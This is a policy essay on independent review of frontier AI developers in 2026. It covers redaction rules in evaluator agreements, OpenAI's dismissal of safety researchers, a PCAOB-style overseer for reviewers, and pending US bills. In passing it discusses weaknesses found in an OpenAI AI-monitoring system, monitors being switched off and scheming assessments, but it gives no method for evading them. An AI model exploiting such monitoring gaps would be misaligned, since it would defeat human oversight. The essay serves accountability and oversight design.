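UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the reviewers said the pilot was not intended to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. Keeping the weaknesses secret made sense until they were fixed, since attackers could have exploited them. That reason became weaker once OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards. It never justified hiding the fact that OpenAI had redacted something, because marking a redaction without giving details would not have helped an attacker.

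The same two organisations got better terms for the Hugging Face inquiry, which overlapped with the pilot. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, and both sides agreed on wording to mark redactions. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on an important cut and refused to let them describe it, they could have changed that statement to tell readers that something was missing.

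Apollo Research's November agreement lets it explain more. It will publish two reports, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. According to terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

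| Agreement | Developer's power over the report | What reviewers may reveal about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published contract terms, 2025 | Written approval before publication | The contract's own terms are confidential |
| OpenAI monitoring pilot, July–August 2026 | Broad public summary only, with sensitive information redacted | Nothing on their own authority |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Agreed descriptions, and whether other important redactions exist |
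| SecureBio at Anthropic, October 2026 | Approval before publication | No right announced |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redaction in narrow categories defined in advance | Whether they think the redactions were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these for readers, mainly because the categories are narrow and both sides fixed them before the review. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could claim almost any internal fact was confidential. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is still valuable, because readers mostly need to know whether the missing material would change their minds.

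### What readers can learn from a redaction

Readers need to know about redactions even if they cannot see what was removed. Suppose panels carry out 100 reviews and find a serious flaw in 20. Every affected developer removes the finding if it can.

If developers can delete findings without saying so, all 100 reports look clean. Readers cannot tell which reports have a hidden flaw, so each carries a 20% chance of one, the same as if nobody had published anything.

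Now suppose panels must mark any redaction that affects their conclusions. The 20 flawed developers still remove the findings, but their reports are marked. Another 10 reports, on sound developers protecting real secrets, are also marked, so 20 of the 30 marked reports conceal a flaw.

| Rule | Reports | Reports concealing a flaw | Chance of a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deletion allowed | 100 that look clean | 20 | 20% |
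| Marks required | 30 marked | 20 | 67% |
| Marks required | 70 unmarked | 0 | 0% |

The zero covers only flaws that the panels found, and a panel with poor access or skill may have missed others.

Marks also give sound developers a reason to redact less. Suppose customers' doubts cost a developer $1 million for each percentage point of suspected risk. A mark then costs about $67 million, so a sound developer would lose less by publishing a secret worth $50 million than by redacting it. If five of the ten sound developers publish, 20 of the remaining 25 marked reports conceal flaws. The suspected risk rises to 80% and the cost of a mark to $80 million, so a developer with a secret worth $75 million will want to publish too. If only one sound developer still has a mark, 20 of the 21 marked reports conceal a flaw, and the developers hiding those flaws gain little because readers assume the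 flaws are there.

This reasoning fails when a sound developer has good reason not to publish the secret. A company should not publish instructions for making a pathogen to prove that it has nothing to hide. Some commercial secrets are also worth far more than any customer trust lost by keeping them. A panel can help such a developer by stating that the withheld material does not change the panel's conclusion, as METR's agreement with Anthropic appears to allow.

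It also fails if redactions become routine. If 70 of the 80 sound developers had redacted something important, only 22% of the 90 marked reports would conceal a flaw, and readers would learn almost nothing from a mark. Developers with flaws therefore benefit when everyone redacts heavily, which is another reason to keep the permitted categories narrow.

Developers must also lose something when readers become suspicious. If customers see only the headline, or buy the best model regardless, a developer loses nothing from a marked report and has no reason to give up even a minor secret.

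The most serious weakness is that a developer may be able to hide a flaw without leaving a mark in the report. Suppose 8 of the 20 flawed developers keep the evidence from the reviewers or persuade them to soften the text. About 10% of the unmarked reports would then conceal a flaw. Anthropic's terms with METR exclude customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, so METR has nothing to redact on those subjects. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. A panel should list exclusions like these next to its redactions, since both leave gaps in the evidence.

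Reviewers can also show where a conclusion depends on evidence that readers cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft internal review, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report with five passages missing from the public version. METR tried to indicate each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. This is more useful than only marking the missing text, because it shows readers which conclusions they cannot check.

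### Publishing what employees say

Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A fair reason for this rule is that employees can be mistaken, pass on rumours or have a grudge against a manager. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in September. The engineer might have misunderstood a planned test, and Apollo should check the claim before publishing it in any case. If Apollo has the monitor's records, it can confirm the gap and publish the finding without an attestation.

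The rule causes more trouble if Apollo does not have those records. It must then ask OpenAI to confirm the story, which reveals what somebody said. If only three people knew about the gap, OpenAI could probably guess who had talked. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo may publish the refusal, but readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which could be anything from a trivial date to a serious failure.

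NPR reports that OpenAI has a process for providing statements about things assessors have learned informally. To protect sources, a panel could ask for many statements at once, including routine ones that no employee had prompted. Each statement should be specific enough to be proved false, such as "The monitor was running on every coding agent from 1 to 30 September" rather than "OpenAI takes monitoring seriously". A named executive should sign each one, so that somebody is answerable if it is untrue.

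Panels should also report what they did to check an attestation. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI attested that the transcripts it had supplied were unredacted. Wijk and colleagues reported this and added that they had noticed no evidence of redaction. Readers can therefore see that they are relying on OpenAI's word and how far the investigators' own observations support it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

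On 1 October 2026, during the negotiations with evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

The three published a letter about their dismissal on 8 October. The next day, OpenAI said in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI gave no details of the breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

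The researchers give a different account. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said he received no examples and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

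According to The Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the Hugging Face investigators, partly through disappearing Signal messages. Its security team reportedly asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their Signal chats. The investigation reportedly began after a September article about Astra's design. The three deny breaking any rules. They also deny being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

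Nobody outside the company can tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have evidence of a serious leak that it cannot describe without making the leak worse. It may also have treated ordinary cooperation with reviewers as misconduct. Disappearing messages would look suspicious to any security team, but people also use them for innocent reasons.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to reviewers even if OpenAI was right. Employees who read both sides' statements cannot tell which conversations are safe, and the easiest way to avoid trouble is to say less. Wang argued that staff would learn that working closely with outside safety groups could cost them their jobs. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with such groups. Nobody has measured whether those researchers have become more cautious.

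Such caution would do the most damage when few people know about a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that ten engineers know of a fault and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to the panel. The panel then has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 5%, the panel's chance falls to 40%. If only two engineers know, the same cut lowers the panel's chance from 51% to about 10%.

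A developer can protect its secrets without leaving staff to guess what they may say. Anthropic has told employees which categories of information they may not share with METR and encourages them to speak freely about the rest. Any developer could put such a list in writing and promise not to punish an employee who follows it in good faith. It could also name someone to settle unclear cases within a day. In a letter that now has more than 200 signatures from researchers, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliation. That protection should cover the staff who talk to reviewers as well as the reviewers themselves.

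### Better rules for publication

The panel can write a full report for people entitled to see confidential information and a shorter one for the public. METR did this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR included in the public one, but none had editorial control.

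The full report should go to someone who can act on it and doesn't want to suppress it. A company's board can delay a release, but its directors may want to protect the company's reputation. A regulator is more independent of the company, but would need secure storage and the legal power to respond. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, METR has suggested sharing sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, and acknowledges that disclosure rules could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

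The public version could still mislead if it left out the worst findings. To prevent this, the same reviewers should write both versions and confirm that the conclusions match. They should also state how many findings the public version omits. For OpenAI's monitoring pilot, this would have let readers see how much of the 61-page report was missing.

A neutral referee could settle disputes over redactions. Suppose the panel plans to publish that a developer's monitor checks only 40% of its agents' actions. The developer objects that rivals could use the figure to estimate its computing budget, while the panel thinks it shows a serious gap in safety. The referee, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, could read the evidence and replace "40%" with "fewer than half", which would tell the public about the gap without disclosing the exact figure.

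Both sides should appoint the referee before the review begins, when neither knows which findings it will want to defend. If the referee has not ruled on a passage by the publication date, the panel should leave it out and mark it as disputed, because the panel can add the passage later but cannot undo its publication. In March 2026, METR did part of a referee's job when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). METR could do this because it was reviewing another organization's report, whereas a panel cannot neutrally judge redactions to its own.

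Developers also need a deadline for comments, since they could otherwise delay a report until it was no longer useful. The Hugging Face investigators published ten days after their last visit to OpenAI. The summary of the monitoring pilot appeared 72 days after that work ended. Some of the delay may have been necessary for repairs, but readers had no agreed deadline to judge it against. A contract could allow ten working days for factual corrections and redaction requests, with an extension only for a security weakness that the developer is still fixing. If the developer missed the deadline, the panel could publish.

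Finally, a panel should always have the right to publish that a developer has refused to provide evidence, sign an attestation or allow a report. Reviewers should also announce their own refusals. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the models Apollo has assessed and records that it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Without that entry, someone who knew that Apollo had examined the model might have assumed that Apollo had found nothing wrong.

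## Who should check the panel?

Apollo's list is useful only if Apollo keeps it honestly, and most of the safeguards described so far also depend on reviewers' honesty. A panel states its own assurance level, declares its own conflicts and decides when it has examined enough evidence. Readers who cannot see that evidence cannot tell whether the panel examined it properly, so they need someone who can inspect the panel's files and judge whether its work supports its report.

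Checking a review costs much less than doing one, and the checker only has to look at a sample, so adding this checker need not lead to an endless chain of checkers. Suppose a review team could save $200,000 by skipping some tests, and an inspector re-examines one review in five closely enough to notice. Skipping the tests stops paying, on average, once the penalty exceeds $1 million. If the inspector would notice only half of the shortcuts, the penalty has to exceed $2 million. A small nonprofit might be unable to pay that, but losing the right to do reviews could cost it even more.

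The threat of a penalty does less to correct honest reviewers who favour a developer without realising it. An inspector who has read every team's files can still help, because they may notice that one team is unusually lenient.

### How the PCAOB checks financial auditors

American accounting firms mostly inspected one another until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, appoints its board members and approves its rules and budget. The PCAOB's money comes mainly from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so an accounting firm cannot punish it by withholding payment.

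A firm must register with the PCAOB before auditing a company listed in the United States. It must then follow the board's standards, which cover how much evidence an auditor needs and what records to keep. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. They choose some finished audits, favouring the riskier ones, then read the working papers and question the auditors. If a firm has broken the rules, the board can fine it, bar individuals or revoke its registration.

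The PCAOB's inspection reports leave out the names of the companies whose audits it examined, and they make criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls public only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year. A body overseeing AI safety reviewers could copy the one-year rule, which gives reviewers a reason to improve. Leaving out developers' names would achieve less, because there are only a handful of developers and readers could often guess which one a criticism concerned.

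Some foreign governments refused to admit PCAOB inspectors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't, looking at their audits of companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had looked alike before inspection became possible, so national differences probably don't explain the gap.

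Inspections also seem to have made company accounts more believable. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor became subject to inspection. Those investors had not seen the auditor's files and were relying on inspectors who could. Readers of a panel's report would also have to rely on someone else to check the panel's files.

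Poor audits are still common, however. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence in at least one area to support the auditor's opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, since inspectors look for risky ones, but 46% is high for a system that had been running for two decades.

The PCAOB has also had trouble keeping its inspection plans confidential. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine. The lists came from current and former PCAOB employees, some of whom had moved to KPMG or hoped to, and KPMG staff used them to clean up the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on training exams. Inspectors of AI reviewers would therefore need their own cooling-off periods and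 should choose their samples as late as possible.

### A similar body for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for reviewers, accredit them, and inspect their work, perhaps by having a second team repeat a review with the same access. It could fine reviewers, revoke their accreditation, or refer serious violations for prosecution. A government would approve its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

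The basic certificate in the proposed graded scheme would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work on a review. Academic researchers could take extra training and review part-time, which would bring in people who do not already work for a developer or a review organisation.

The overseer could itself fall under the influence of a government or the AI industry. Brundage and colleagues propose reducing this risk by funding the overseer from several sources, letting more than one government appoint and remove board members, and giving many seats to people from outside both AI and auditing. These are sensible rules, though governments that disagree about AI might struggle to agree on a board.

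Revocation is a powerful threat only if the overseer can carry it out without doing too much harm. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four firms to audit most large American companies, and striking off another would have caused serious disruption. Frontier AI has even fewer specialists in some subjects. If only two organisations can test for deception and one loses its accreditation, every developer has to use the other. The overseer therefore needs smaller penalties that it would actually use, such as suspending one endorsement or barring the person who led a bad review.

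The main U.S. bill for licensing reviewers is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced in July 2026, it would have an Under Secretary of Commerce license "independent verification organizations". Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the plan proved materially misleading, the organisation lost its independence from the AI industry, or new technology made its methods obsolete.

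The Under Secretary would also revoke a licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to be too dangerous. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This makes reviewers accountable for results as well as paperwork. But a reviewer worried about losing its licence could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, and a developer given 200 recommendations might overlook the three that matter. The overseer should ask reviewers to rank their findings, and should consider the quality of that ranking when judging the reviewers.

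Letting each applicant propose its own methods helps because official standards may take years to change while AI changes within months, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, praises it for not writing detailed technical standards into law. However, an applicant might propose easy tests to attract developers, and the Under Secretary would depend on the office's staff to recognise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the July bill makes little provision for that office.

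Some checking could begin without a law. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for regular public analysis of reviewers' work, including whether different reviewers reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This analysis would expose vague reports fairly well, but it would be much worse at catching a reviewer who skipped tests and wrote a convincing report anyway, because the analysts would have no right to see the reviewer's files.

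### Three sources of a panel's authority

A panel may get its authority from the developer's consent, from a licence granted by a public supervisor, or from being part of the government.

| Source of authority | Access | Confidentiality | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | As deep as the developer likes, for as long as it likes | Contract | Depends on the reviewers' reputation and the terms |
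| Private body under public supervision | A legal duty to admit a licensed reviewer | Contract, backed by possible loss of the licence | An inspector can vouch for work that readers cannot see |
| Government reviewer | Strong with legal powers, otherwise voluntary | Official secrecy rules and secure storage | Depends on what the government publishes and whether people trust it |

Voluntary agreements are quick. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. They aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A voluntary agreement can also go further than a cautious legislature would, as with METR's access to Anthropic.

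But a developer that invites reviewers can stop inviting them, and can ignore what they find. President Trump has encouraged what AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) calls "self-policing" by the industry. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A voluntary panel's only tool is publicity, and the developer may control part of that.

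Under public supervision, a developer would still deal with private specialists but could not refuse them access. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private reviewers because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe. It points out that much of the best independent work comes from small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licence would strengthen their negotiating position, and several organisations could try different methods.

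Supervision also has drawbacks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. A CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote warns that the industry could capture the system, and that the system could create "regulatory moats", rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The July bill reduces the danger of moats by requiring licensed verification only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It does less to prevent capture, because the licensed reviewers would have so few customers.

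A government reviewer has no customers to please. Officials may also know things that private reviewers cannot, such as which weapons a hostile state is trying to build. A government can force a company to give it access if the law allows it, and already has secure places to keep what it learns. But a government can lose much of this advantage, as the experience of 2026 shows.

### How government review fared in 2026

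The American government's main AI testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models before release by agreement with developers and used to publish reports on the models' abilities. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause those reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that officials also made CAISI take down an announcement of new testing agreements.

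The June order gave CAISI no role. It asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that the tests of hacking ability would be classified, and that the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered. The order disclaimed any power to license models, but companies might still have felt they had little choice, since refusing could bring them trouble over national security.

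In August the White House told a few technology companies that it would not publish the finished framework, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. Companies that had not attended might stay out because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. The secrecy damaged access as well as public trust.

Britain's AI Security Institute could not compel Anthropic to submit the model it withheld. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that this raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI. At about the same time, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had investigated OpenAI's security incidents, apparently METR. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but a developer that can choose its reviewers can turn down even a government and choose a reviewer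 it prefers.

Legal powers would have solved the British problem but not the American one. A government that publishes nothing has a publication factor of zero in the formula for d, the chance that a panel reports a flaw publicly, so the public learns nothing from its silence, however good its tests are. A secret review may still make people safer, because the government can act on what it finds, for example by asking the company to delay a release.

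Even a compulsory review can be weak if the agency has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. A company with several models ready at once might be able to release some of them before testing was complete because the testers were busy.

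### What a government reviewer can reasonably keep secret

Keeping tests secret stops developers from training models to pass them. It can also protect material that is dangerous in itself, such as the answer key to a test on biological weapons. A classified hacking test may also reveal which weaknesses in foreign systems an intelligence agency knows about.

None of these reasons justifies hiding the existence of a review or its result. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares AI review with export controls, where the government has long published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants the government to state which abilities trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will need one. She also wants each review to end in one of a few defined outcomes,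 with written reasons, and the developer to be able to appeal.

De Mooy proposes that developers should be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop them. This protects developers from endless delay. But an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default, a weakness the Institute for Security and Technology found in the CAISI proposal. A short extension would be safer, with the agency publicly stating how long it will last and why it is needed.

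She would require the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Without them, a company could advertise that its model had completed the government's review, and customers would not know whether any model had ever failed. Keeping the test methods secret is a reason to have an overseer, because the public can't check the tests itself. An inspector with security clearance could check them and report to Congress on whether they were any good.

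### What the law requires in December 2026

No American federal law requires a frontier developer to admit outside reviewers. The table shows the main rules and proposals as of 5 December.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Who picks the reviewers | What they may see | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | The developer | The model and, where appropriate, its internals and training data | EU AI Office, from the developer |
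| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer, if it uses any | Whatever the developer allows | The public gets a summary of their involvement |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | The developer hires its compliance auditor, and the government licenses verifiers | Safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and fixes | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in |
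| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | Private verifiers, with the method of selection not given | Advanced models before release | A federal regulator, which must approve the release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government | Models before internal or public use, from inside the company | Commerce Department |

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories appoint qualified independent evaluators to test for each systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched and found nobody suitable. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as an adequate search. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified reviewers are scarce,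 so a company could often honestly say it found nobody, but the company also judges who is suitable.

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to hire any. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law also defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported.

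California may soon go much further. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom that would put every major AI company under ongoing oversight by independent evaluators and let the state shut down a model in an emergency. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor has promised to follow through. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to Tam's survey of the new rules, *United States*.

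The July FRONTIER Act contains two kinds of outside review. A large developer would hire an auditor every year to check that it was following its own safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer could pay for the work. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defines an acceptable risk as one that a model's expected benefits outweigh, so verifiers would have to make a very broad judgement. The verifier's job is more important than the auditor's because a company could pass the audit by following a bad framework.

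Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law, whereas the July version would have stopped states from adding new audit requirements. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

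*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which would give reviewers definite rules to check.

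Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. But most of it would take effect only 18 months after becoming law, and its reviewers would work for a government that silenced its own testing unit in June. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the reviewers to publish their conclusions and protecting them from dismissal over unwelcome ones. A president would find it harder to silence the private verifiers in the other two bills, but developers could befriend them more easily.

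A supervised private system looks best on this evidence, provided that the supervisor assigns reviewers as well as licensing them, to prevent shopping for lenient reviewers. The government should keep a smaller testing staff of its own to handle classified subjects and repeat some of the private reviewers' work. None of the American bills clearly does all of this.

### Protecting reviewers who act in good faith

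Reviewers who publish bad news risk being sued as well as losing their next invitation. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue, and even a weak case might ruin a small nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues worry that reviewers will respond by refusing to examine the most dangerous systems, where their work is most useful. Developers can also close the accounts of researchers who test public models without an invitation, for asking the sort of question a criminal would ask.

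The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Security researchers already have some such protection when they look for software flaws. But at a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that the law needs to explicitly cover other AI risks, such as discrimination and harmful answers. A researcher who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm has not found a security flaw in the ordinary sense.

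Brundage and colleagues propose protecting reviewers from lawsuits and account closures if they test under published rules, disclose problems responsibly and do not steal or misuse sensitive information. The protection would not be automatic, since a court could decide afterwards whether a reviewer had met these conditions. Developers could already promise much the same protection by contract.

The EU code already includes such a promise for independent evaluators who study models after release. Signatories agree not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which should not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms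 would also suit an embedded panel if a clause on trade secrets were added.

A safe harbour can be too broad. Suppose a panel carelessly approves a model that then helps someone attack a hospital. If the law fully protects the panel, and the developer escapes blame because it relied on the panel, the hospital has nobody to sue. The law should therefore protect the panel for honest mistakes but not for gross carelessness, and the developer should remain liable for its model whatever the panel concluded. Brundage and colleagues are especially wary of giving developers broad immunity in return for a shallow review, which would reward them for finding an undemanding reviewer.

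People who report misconduct need protection as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Developers' employees are the obvious people to protect, but a junior reviewer may also see a team leader drop a finding to please the company, and an NDA with the developer might stop that reviewer from telling anyone. A law that creates an overseer should let reviewers take such complaints and the evidence to it in confidence without breaching their NDAs.
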